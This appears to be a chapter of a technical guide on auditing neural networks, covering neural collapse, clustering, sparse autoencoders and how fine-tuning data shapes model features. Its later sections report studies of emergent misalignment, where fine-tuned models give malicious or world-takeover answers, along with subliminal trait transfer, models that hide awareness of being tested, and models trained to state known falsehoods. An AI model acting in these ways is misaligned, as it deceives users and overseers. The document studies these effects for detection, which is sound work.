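Training a network to recognise a class does not directly require it to keep the subclasses apart. In an extreme case called *neural collapse*, the activations for all the training examples of a class converge on almost the same point in the last hidden layer. The classes' average activations also become equally far apart, so a network that sorts photographs would place cars as far from trucks as from dogs. This tends to happen when training continues after the network has stopped making mistakes on the training data.

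Researchers measure the first part of neural collapse by dividing the variation within classes by the variation between them. In one dimension, if the averages of two classes are −1 and 1 and the variance within each is 0.01, this ratio is 0.01. (The standard measure, NC₁, also divides by the number of classes, which gives 0.005.)

Subclasses can remain in the activations even when the ratio is very small. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into five arbitrary pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs. They trained a ResNet-18 network on the five labels until its activations had apparently collapsed. They then split each pair into two clusters and trained a linear classifier to predict the clusters. After they matched the clusters to the original classes, the classifier sorted new images into the ten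 classes with more than 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels.

But dogs and aeroplanes look very different. When Yang, Steinhardt and Hu used natural groupings from a larger data set, bicycles mixed with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, but buses and trains stayed separate from the bicycles. The result also depended on the network. VGG, an older design, showed no such substructure in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

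Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) tested this more systematically in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*. They trained networks on broad ImageNet classes whose subclasses were not labelled. Agreement between clusters and subclasses was low but above chance. It improved substantially when the researchers assigned subclasses to broad classes at random. If the members of a class have little in common, learning separate features for each subclass may be the simplest way to recognise the class.

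This could explain why the two medical examples differ. A chest drain is easy to see, but degenerative joint disease is subtle, and only 60% of its cases were labeled abnormal. Medical subclasses are often variants of one disease, so they probably resemble the natural groupings more than the random ones.

Structure from the inputs can also fade during training. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on 800 artificial inputs, each with an identification number, a colour word and a shape word. The label was one of eight combinations, such as "red circle". For RSA, they wrote down two possible similarity tables. In one, similarity was the number of attributes two inputs shared, so a red circle was closer to a red square than to a blue star. In the other, only inputs with the same label were similar.

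After 30 passes through the data, the networks' activations resembled the first table, almost perfectly in some models. By 10,000 passes they had moved towards the second, as neural collapse predicts. At both stages, the larger models matched the corresponding table more closely than the smaller ones did, so limited capacity did not cause the early structure. The label structure was generally strongest near the output, and traces of shared attributes could remain in earlier layers.

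The two results are compatible because the shared attributes here connect different labels, whereas the CIFAR-10 subclasses lay inside one label and remained after 1,000 passes. In both studies, structure from the inputs appeared earlier in training than structure from the labels. It is unclear how far this applies to large language models, which usually train on most of their text only once.

A subclass missing from the network's clusters is not always a fault. If plain and ridged caps have identical activations in the last hidden layer, the network must sort both equally well. But an auditor should check whether the activations also match on new examples, because studies disagree about whether collapse extends beyond the training data.

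### Choosing layers, checkpoints and clusters

The last hidden layer is the natural place to look for groups with different error rates, but other variables may be visible only in earlier layers. Livezey, Hwang and Bouchard (2019) showed this in *Hangul Fonts Dataset* with images of Korean syllables, each written as one block containing an initial consonant, a vowel and sometimes a final consonant. In networks trained to name the initial consonant, clusters matched the vowel and the layout of the block better than chance in the early layers but not in the final ones.

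The best layer also depends on the architecture. Nguyen and Kornblith found the closest match to the true subclasses at the end of ResNet-50, but at the first of the last three layers (all fully connected) in VGG-16. Linear probes became more accurate at almost every step through ResNet-50, while the quality of the clusters went up and down. A probe may therefore still detect a subclass that forms no cluster, if someone can label examples of it.

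If the developers saved copies of the network during training, it makes sense to cluster an early copy as well as the final one. If a subclass appears only in the early copy, the network could distinguish it at first but later merged it with others. If a subclass appears in neither copy, the next step is to cluster embeddings from a separate model to find out whether the difference is visible in the images.

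The auditor should use more clusters than the number of subclasses they expect, because a rare subclass can otherwise be merged into a large cluster. Nguyen and Kornblith tried up to ten times as many clusters as subclasses. Since purity tends to rise with the number of clusters, the auditor should report a measure corrected for chance, such as the ARI, and compare it with the score for an untrained network. Each subclass also needs enough test examples for a meaningful error rate.

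Finally, the procedure needs repeating on networks trained from different random starting weights. Nguyen and Kornblith found that the clusters in such networks matched the true subclasses about equally well but often grouped different images together. The ARI between the networks' clusters was low in most layers, though it was higher in the late layers when the subclasses in a class were unrelated. A cluster that appears in only one network may still describe a real failure of that network, but it is poor evidence of a subclass in the data.

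### Clusters that exist only in the plot

Researchers often look for clusters in a two-dimensional plot made with t-SNE or UMAP, methods that try to keep neighbouring points together. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that a t-SNE plot can't show how well separated the clusters are, because for any clustered data set there is another with arbitrarily weak clusters and the same possible t-SNE plots.

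Adding the same number to every squared distance does not affect t-SNE, but it can lower the silhouette score. Suppose examples are at a distance of 1 from others in their own cluster and 2 from those in the other cluster, for a silhouette score of 0.5. The squared distances are 1 and 4. Adding 100 to both gives distances of √101 and √104, or 10.05 and 10.20, and the silhouette score falls to about 0.015. The t-SNE plot can still show the same two clusters. Distances between points in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal in this way, so real data can have the same problem.

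A plot can also fail to show real clusters. Bergam and colleagues made two clear clusters disappear from a t-SNE plot by adding one point at the average of the data. Running the method several times is a useful check, but it isn't enough. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that clusters change from run to run on some data sets, but that on others the plots are extremely stable even though they fit noise.

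The CIFAR-10 experiment used t-SNE before clustering, and GEORGE uses UMAP, but in both cases the researchers checked the clusters against true labels. An auditor without such labels can calculate silhouette scores on the original activations instead of the plotted points. The auditor can also generate random activations with the same averages and correlations but no clusters, and put them through the same procedure. If the resulting plot also shows islands, the islands in the real plot are not evidence of subclasses.

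## Look for learned features that nobody listed

Probes need labels, and a variable that takes up little of the representation may not form any clusters. If a layer of the cap sorter encodes glare from a lamp, and nobody listed glare as a variable, probing and clustering could both miss it. Researchers therefore also search the activations for features without using labels, then work out what those features mean.

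### More features than dimensions

The simplest search would be to look at the inputs that produce a large value in each neuron, meaning each position in the activation vector. But many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls the most famous example, a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

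The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This works as long as few of the features are present at once. For example, a layer with two neurons could represent three features using the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart.

If only the second feature is present, at strength 1, the activation vector is (−0.5, 0.87). Projecting it onto the three directions gives −0.5, 1 and −0.5. ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros, which leaves the correct reading of 0, 1 and 0. If the first two features are both present, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, and if all three are present, they cancel out. The first neuron changes with all three features, so you can't tell from its value alone which is present.

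### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

The sparse autoencoder, which ConceptScope used to find beaches in photographs of turtles, tries to recover such directions from the activations alone. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the standard design. An encoder turns the activation vector h into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

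A decoder then tries to rebuild the activation vector as a weighted sum of directions:

ĥ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Each dᵢ is a direction in the dictionary, and fᵢ is how strongly it is active on this input. A *dictionary feature* is one such pair. Training adjusts e, b, c and d to minimise

(average of ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages the use of many features at once. The penalty includes the length of dᵢ because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid it by making the activations tiny and the directions very long. Another common design, TopK, has no sparsity penalty and keeps only the K largest activations.

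In the example, the penalty favours a dictionary with the three true directions over one with the directions up, down, left and right. Both rebuild (−0.5, 0.87) perfectly, but the first uses one feature, at a penalty of λ, while the second needs 0.5 of "left" and 0.87 of "up", at a penalty of 1.37λ.

The penalty can also favour the wrong features. On the original caps, red and round always occur together. Even if the network gives them separate directions at right angles, the penalty for using both at strength 1 is 2λ, while the penalty for a single "red and round" direction is only 1.41λ, so the autoencoder will tend to merge them. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the general point that no method of this kind can separate two features that always occur together in its data. As with a probe, the examples need to include some red squares.

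### Naming the features

The autoencoder doesn't name the directions it finds. To name one, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what those inputs have in common. When there are tens of thousands of directions, researchers usually have a language model do this.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give one model up to 15 of the passages that most strongly activate a feature and ask it for a short description. A second model sees only the description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the feature, and must identify which ones do. Its accuracy is the feature's interpretability score, so guessing gives a score of about 0.5.

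For images, *Discover-then-Name* (2024) names each feature using CLIP's embeddings of a large vocabulary, much as Domino finds phrases for its groups.

Descriptions can be wrong even when the feature is simple. Cammarata mentions a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In many of these cases, the next word turned out to be "boat", which the naming tool missed because it used only the preceding text.

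### Matching the features with the inventory

An auditor can run the labelled examples through the network and the autoencoder, then compare every dictionary feature with every listed variable. The auditor computes precision and recall as for clusters, treating the examples that activate a feature as the cluster. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), combines the two.

Suppose the inventory of the 1,000 caps omits lamp glare, which appears on 300 of the 500 red caps. One dictionary feature is active on 290 of the caps with glare and on 10 red caps without glare.

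| Variable | On the list? | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Yes | 100% | 60% | 0.75 |
| Blue | Yes | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Lamp glare | No | 97% | 97% | 0.97 |

An auditor who paired each feature with its best match on the list would label this one "red", with perfect precision. The low recall suggests that something is missing. Comparing the red caps that activate the feature with those that don't would reveal the glare.

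The leftovers on both sides need different treatment:

| Leftover | Possible reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Several features match one variable | The dictionary has split it | Match them as a group |
| A feature matches only part of a variable | An unlisted variable or a subclass | Compare active and inactive examples |
| A feature has no clear description | A poor description, or no single property behind it | Try again with weaker and random activations |
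| A variable has no feature | Too rare, or spread over several features | Train a probe |

Splitting is common in large dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. A variable that lies on a curve, such as the months on a circle, can also produce several features, each covering one arc.

A probe is the better tool for the last row. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, discuss a test on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers using dictionary features did no better than classifiers using the original activations. They point out that a reconstruction contains less information than the original. They consider sparse autoencoders useful mainly for discovering concepts that nobody specified beforehand.

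Once an auditor has identified a leftover feature, they can label it in the data like any other variable and count how often it occurs with each answer. The odds ratio for the glare is about 1,500 after adding 0.5 to each cell of the table of counts, so the glare is an obvious candidate for a shortcut.

The auditor then has to test whether the network uses the feature, for example by setting it to zero and checking the output. Templeton and colleagues did this with a text that says John wants to be alone and leaves the model to fill in how he feels. Of the two features with the largest effect on the answer "sad", one tracked a wish to be alone and the other tracked sadness. Of the three most active features, leaving aside those for the start of the text, one tracked the word "alone" and another tracked the "be" in "want to be". The most active features are therefore not always the ones to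 test first.

Tens of thousands of leftover features are too many to examine one by one, but they can be ranked by how well they predict the network's mistakes. Peng, Movva and colleagues describe a similar approach, in which researchers use features to find out which concepts predict clicks on news headlines. But even if none of 73,728 features had a real link to the mistakes, about 737 would pass a test at the 1% level by chance, so the top-ranked features should be checked on new examples.

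### The missing London boroughs

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic made the best-known attempt to find out how complete such a dictionary can be. They trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial language models. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token (a word or part of a word), and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

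The researchers checked whether a concept had its own feature by giving the model a prompt that named the concept and taking the five most active features at the last token. The model wrote a description of each feature, and a person judged whether any description was specifically about the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary.

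The network must somehow represent the boroughs that have no dictionary feature of their own. Templeton and colleagues point out that several broader features can identify a concept together, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" do for New York City. A missing dictionary feature is therefore weak evidence that the network does not encode the concept.

The researchers then took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the autoencoders' training data. Common concepts almost always had a feature and rare ones usually did not. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having its own feature was slightly below

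1 / (number of live features)

A feature counts as live if it was active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, leaving about 12 million live ones, so the threshold was a little under one occurrence per 12 million tokens. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live features to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. If 65% of its features were dead, it would need nearly 3 billion in total.

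Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) show in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* why the loss leads to such a rule. Suppose a concept occurs in a fraction p of the inputs. Each time it occurs, leaving it out adds an error of 1 to the loss, while giving it a dictionary feature adds only the penalty λ. The feature therefore lowers the average loss by p(1 − λ), so the best use of N features is to cover the N most common concepts. If the nth most common concept has a frequency proportional to 1/n, as word frequencies roughly do, the cut-off frequency is proportional to 1/N.

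Curved features could make the dictionary even less complete. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a single common curved feature took up most of a dictionary with 100 million entries, which then covered only 3 million features. They don't know whether this happens in real networks. In their toy experiments, it depended on the feature's exact shape.

### Whose training data set the threshold?

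The frequency rule involves two training sets, so it doesn't directly connect the structure of a training set with the features a network learns. The model has to learn the concept from its own data, and the concept then has to appear often enough in the autoencoder's data to get a feature. Templeton and colleagues trained the autoencoders on a mixture of text very similar to Claude 3 Sonnet's training data, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. They acknowledge that their results can't show which frequency matters.

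For the boroughs, the autoencoder seems a more likely bottleneck than the model, because the model had learned all of them. Michaud and colleagues' calculation also uses the frequency in the autoencoder's data. The study is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears to be that common concepts have cleaner representations in the model. The work on linear relations supports that idea better.

One way to separate the two is to keep the model fixed and train autoencoders on different texts. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg did this with five collections of text and two models that turn passages into embeddings. Any two dictionaries for the same model shared between 26% and 59% of their features, so a large part of each dictionary depended on the text the researchers chose for the autoencoder. An auditor worried about a rare disease should therefore train the autoencoder on plenty of scans of it,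 even if the network saw only a few.

### Similar scores from random networks

Because a dictionary depends so much on the autoencoder's data, it might describe the data more than the network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder, and the researchers measured how well the descriptions predicted where the features were active.

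In the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the AUROCs for the trained and random versions overlapped, but in the smallest models the random versions did worse. Reconstruction scores for the trained and random versions were often similar.

In a further control that helps explain this, the researchers fed the trained model a new random vector each time a word occurred, so "bridge" never had the same vector twice. The AUROC fell almost to chance. A network with random weights still receives the same vector for "bridge" every time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word and a language model can describe it correctly, even though the network has learned nothing.

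The algebra is simple for a layer that only multiplies by a table of weights W. If the input is a sum of a few features, x = Σ zᵢdᵢ, the output is

Wx = Σ zᵢ(Wdᵢ)

Multiplying by W changes the directions but not the amounts zᵢ, so the output is as sparse a mixture as the input, whether W is trained or random. Nonlinear steps make this inexact, but in Heap and colleagues' small experiments, random networks seemed to preserve or even increase the sparse structure.

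Dictionary features can match the inventory well simply because both describe the same examples. An auditor should therefore train a second autoencoder on an untrained copy of the network and compare its features with the same inventory. As with probes, only the difference between the two matches is evidence of what training added, though the trained network may also use features that the untrained copy has.

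Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random networks when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. They expressed this spread as an entropy, which is 0 bits for a feature that is active only on "bridge" and 3 bits for one that is equally active on eight tokens. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained networks but tended to stay low in the random ones, which suggests that the random networks' features mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

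They also cite a chess study in which autoencoders found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because many of its concepts are already rare in the input, whereas useful concepts in a board game need not be.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested the autoencoder instead of the network. They trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, along with three partly random versions. The first kept the decoder's directions fixed at random values, and the second did the same with the encoder's. The third, "soft-frozen" version let the decoder's directions move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

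| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third measure, sparse probing, picks the dictionary feature that best matches a concept such as positive sentiment and uses it alone to classify texts. With 73,728 features to choose from, almost any concept will match some feature by chance.

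But the soft-frozen version is much less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point, whereas two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The fully frozen versions did noticeably worse on some measures. They explained only about 60% of the variance, and with a frozen encoder only about 30% of features had interpretability scores above 0.7. The results are strong evidence that the usual scores aren't enough to validate a dictionary, but they only weakly support the claim that trained dictionaries are no better than random ones.

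Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, so they could check directly whether an autoencoder had found the right ones. When some features were much more common than others, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of which were among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

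When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three designs recovered almost none, although those three still explained about 67% of the variance. A good reconstruction therefore does not show that the dictionary contains the right features, and the choice of design can greatly affect how many are recovered.

### What defenders reply

Neither group of critics concludes that sparse autoencoders learn nothing. Heap and colleagues say that trained networks may contain features that random ones lack, and Korznikov and colleagues direct their criticism at the tests.

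Some features in Claude 3 Sonnet are also hard to explain as structure carried over from the input. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to pictures of the bridge as well as to text, though they had trained the autoencoder only on text. A network with random weights would be unlikely to represent a photograph and a phrase with the same direction.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg offer a more general defence. They assume that activations are sums of a few basic features, and prove that, under certain conditions, larger dictionaries should recover more of these features, starting with the most common. This would explain why a dictionary misses rare features. The theory also predicts that features found by a small dictionary will reappear in every larger one.

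They tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 had a match in all five larger ones. Broad features that had split into narrower ones sometimes returned in even larger dictionaries. They also compared dictionaries trained on different texts and found an overlap of 26% to 59%. For principal component analysis, the overlap was mostly zero and never above 15%.

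This makes it less likely that the features are arbitrary, but it doesn't answer Heap and colleagues' objection, because structure that passes through random weights could also reappear in dictionaries of every size. An auditor needs both checks and should also repeat the training with different random seeds, because Peng, Kleinberg and Garg cite work in which changing only the seed changed the features.

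In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the classic examples of superposition and that most neurons can be understood without an autoencoder. Cammarata ran preliminary checks on the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of cases had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

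If this holds up, auditors could match neurons directly with the inventory. But the names would still come from the texts someone chose to show the network. The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026), replying in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether the explanations also work on nonsense text, malicious prompts and patterns the network has to learn from the prompt. An unlisted feature would matter most on these inputs.

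### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic has since moved away from the goal behind the 2024 study. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but over the past year had turned towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate misbehaviour by current models and a concern that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Nanda, Engels and colleagues had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

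The change reflects a judgement about which research is most useful, and doesn't show that dictionaries fail to find unlisted features. Work on dictionaries continues. For example, Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) include a new "turn-averaged" sparse autoencoder.

A newer method replaces the dictionary with ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Nobody has to list the possible features beforehand. The researchers used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but did not say so. They checked these findings with independent methods because the training rewards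 accurate reconstruction, not truthful descriptions.

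## Check what fine-tuning data teaches beyond its visible content

Developers often adapt a finished language model to a new job by fine-tuning it on a few thousand examples. Fine-tuning can strengthen features the model already had, including some that would not appear in a description of the examples. An inventory of the data can therefore miss these features, even if it looks complete because the data set is small enough for a person to read through.

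### Insecure code and unrelated questions

The best-known case is an experiment that Betley and colleagues published in 2025. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the data as 6,000 requests for Python code, answered with code that had security flaws. After OpenAI's GPT-4o was fine-tuned on this data, it also gave malicious answers, some about harming people or taking over the world, to questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

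The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that it was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected afterwards for showing interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance. The 6% is the fairer figure, but it doesn't measure the rate in ordinary use, because the questions were written to bring out misalignment.

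*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not occur with two control data sets, one of secure code and one of insecure code framed as educational. In an inventory of the data, a "security flaw" column would look the same for both sets of insecure code, but only one of them made the model misaligned. The inventory would also need a column for why the code was insecure.

The format of the data also matters. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) converted data sets between advice and code without changing their content. On average, the code versions caused about half as much misalignment as the advice versions.

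The effect also varies between models. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on secure and insecure code. Only two, with 235 and 671 billion weights, were significantly more misaligned after the insecure code in both of their runs. But smaller models can become misaligned after training on other data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 7 to 27 billion weights on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers to eight unrelated questions 17% to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice.

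### A feature for toxic characters

Wang and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder:

1. They measured each feature's average activity on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning.
2. They ranked the 2.1 million features by how much their activity had increased and kept the top 1,000.
3. They added each feature's direction to the original model's activations, and subtracted the most promising ones from those of the misaligned models.
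4. They kept the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment and read the texts that activated them.

The strongest feature was active on speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it "toxic persona". Adding it made the original model give misaligned answers, and subtracting it made the misaligned models give fewer. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm.

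Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Strengthening a malicious character makes insecure code more likely, which reduces the error on the fine-tuning data. The same character also says malicious things about other subjects, so the model does too.

The toxic feature could reveal a problem before the model's answers did. When the researchers mixed good and bad examples, the model gave misaligned answers once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was already substantially more active with 5% bad examples.

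This complicates Schreiber and Goldstein's proposal to stop training early. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task before its answers became significantly worse than those of the secure-code version. Stopping at that point avoids the visible misalignment, but the internal change may already have begun.

Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four models. In Gemma 3 27B, adding one feature made 62% of the answers misaligned, more than any of their fine-tuning runs did. Randomly chosen features whose activity had shifted a lot almost never had this effect. The size of the shift did not predict how strongly a feature affected the answers, so ranking features by their shift can't replace adding them and checking the answers.

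The researchers also searched a million web documents for the ones that most activated these features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same content did. A sinister theme is therefore a poor predictor of whether fine-tuning on a data set will cause misalignment.

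### Is there one misaligned persona?

Li and colleagues dispute that the model simply takes on an evil persona. They averaged the original model's activations over the training prompts and measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that average. The fine-tuned model tended to give worse answers to prompts closer to this average, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. They averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported results from the best layer for each model, so the relationship is probably weaker for a single prompt. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no such consistent pattern.

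Removing a direction found in one misaligned model may also fail to reduce misalignment in another. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo-3.1-32B on bad medical advice, and 4.5% of its answers were then misaligned. Removing that model's own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a version trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

The training method matters too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which the same insecure code activated a persona direction with one method but not with another. The method that did was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights W₀ and trains only a small addition:

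W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are narrow tables of weights. Their shared inner dimension, r, is called the *rank*, and α sets the size of the addition. Changing all the weights directly did not activate the persona direction.

These results fit a weaker version of OpenAI's account. Persona features can contribute to misalignment, but which features matter on which prompts depends on the data and the training method. An auditor who checks only for the toxic feature could miss a model that became misaligned in another way.

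### Traits that pass through numbers

A careful reader can see that something is wrong with insecure code, but not with the training data in *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A "teacher" model is instructed to love cats and then continues sequences of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. They fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, without the instruction, and ask for its favourite animal. In some cases, the student names cats much more often than it did before fine-tuning.

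In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the student acquired the teacher's trait when the two had the same starting weights, but generally not when they came from different models. This suggests that the numbers did not contain a universal code for "cat", because such a code should have worked whichever model the student came from.

A short calculation shows why the starting weights could matter. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount d. Its outputs then differ by about Jd, where J lists how strongly each output responds to each weight. A small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights in the direction Jᵀ(Jd). The overlap between this step and d is

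dᵀJᵀJd = ‖Jd‖²

This can't be negative for any input, so copying the teacher's numbers moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them. The argument fails if the two models start from different weights. It also covers only small changes to weights, while the cat-loving teacher differs from the student only in its instructions. The argument is therefore at best a partial explanation.

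Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile in the open models they tested. It was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instruction that precedes a conversation. One student trained with a prompt that began "You are ChatGPT" named wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the same prompt, but in only 0.9% under "You are Qwen". The baseline was 8.9%.

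They conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. That may be true of these models, but LoRA is a common method, and Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whose fine-tuning method OpenAI does not disclose. Reading examples written by a model is not enough to rule out this effect, so the inventory should also record which model wrote them and under what instructions.

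### Persona vectors

If people can't see the problem in the text, the model's own activations may still reveal it. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) developed *persona vectors* for this purpose. A persona vector is a direction for a trait such as dishonesty, and researchers can derive it from a description of the trait:

1. Write pairs of opposite system prompts, such as one that asks for dishonest answers and one that asks for honest ones.
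2. Have the model answer the same questions under both, and average its activations for each group.
3. Subtract the second average from the first. The result, usually scaled to a length of 1, is the persona vector v.
4. For each training example, which pairs a prompt x with an answer y, have the model write its own answer y′ to the same prompt.
5. Calculate the *projection difference*, and average it over the data set.

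Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula as

projection difference = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where a(x, y) is the activation vector for the prompt with that answer. A positive average predicts that training will strengthen the trait.

Suppose the averages are (2, 1.5) under the dishonest prompts and (0.5, −0.5) under the honest ones. The difference is (1.5, 2), which has a length of 2.5, so v is (0.6, 0.8). Two training examples might then give these results:

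| Prompt | Training answer | Model's own answer | Projections | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A medical question | (1, 1.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.8 and 0.7 | 1.1 |
| A request for a liar's speech in a play | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.25) | 2.0 and 1.9 | 0.1 |

The speech has the higher projection, but the model would have written something similar anyway, so training on it teaches the model little. The medical answer is much further from what the model would have written.

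A direction found before fine-tuning is useful only if it keeps its meaning afterwards. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives some evidence that it can, since vectors derived early in a model's pretraining could still steer the finished model.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues reported a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a persona vector and how strongly the model then showed the trait. They measured the shift after training, so the correlation doesn't establish how well the data predict the shift. Kowal and colleagues tested the prediction more directly. They scored the examples in four data sets, each half harmless and half bad, and trained again without the highest-scoring examples, which substantially reduced the trait.

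Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds with the projection difference, 57 seconds with a version that leaves out the model's own answers, and 1,161 seconds with influence functions, an established method that estimates how each example changes the trained model. The projection difference can be derived from a version of influence functions, but only by ignoring how the weights connect one example to another. It is therefore a rough approximation, and auditors should test it by retraining where they can.

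### Where the predictions fail

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found a case in which persona vectors gave little warning. They trained a model to state false versions of 12 recent news facts, using two data sets for each fact. They produced one data set by instructing a model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false, and the other by giving the model a detailed story in which the falsehood was true. They then removed these instructions from the training data.

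For 11 of the 12 facts, the first data set caused more misalignment, but the two had similar projections on all eight persona vectors. The vectors detected that the data were false but not how much harm the data would do. The researchers compared each data set with a matched true version, whereas the original formula uses the model's own answers and might have done somewhat better. Content filters did no better than the vectors. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any of these data sets, although it and a language-model judge caught 76% to 99% of openly harmful advice.

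A different measurement predicted the misalignment well, but it can only be made after training. The researchers used a probe that scores statements as true or false, and measured how far the true version of a fact still scored above the false one. Across the first kind of data set, this margin had a correlation of 0.96 with the rate of misaligned answers. The most misaligned models were those that stated the falsehood while the probe still scored the truth higher. The sample was small, at twelve facts, and one of them, about Pluto, did not fit the pattern.

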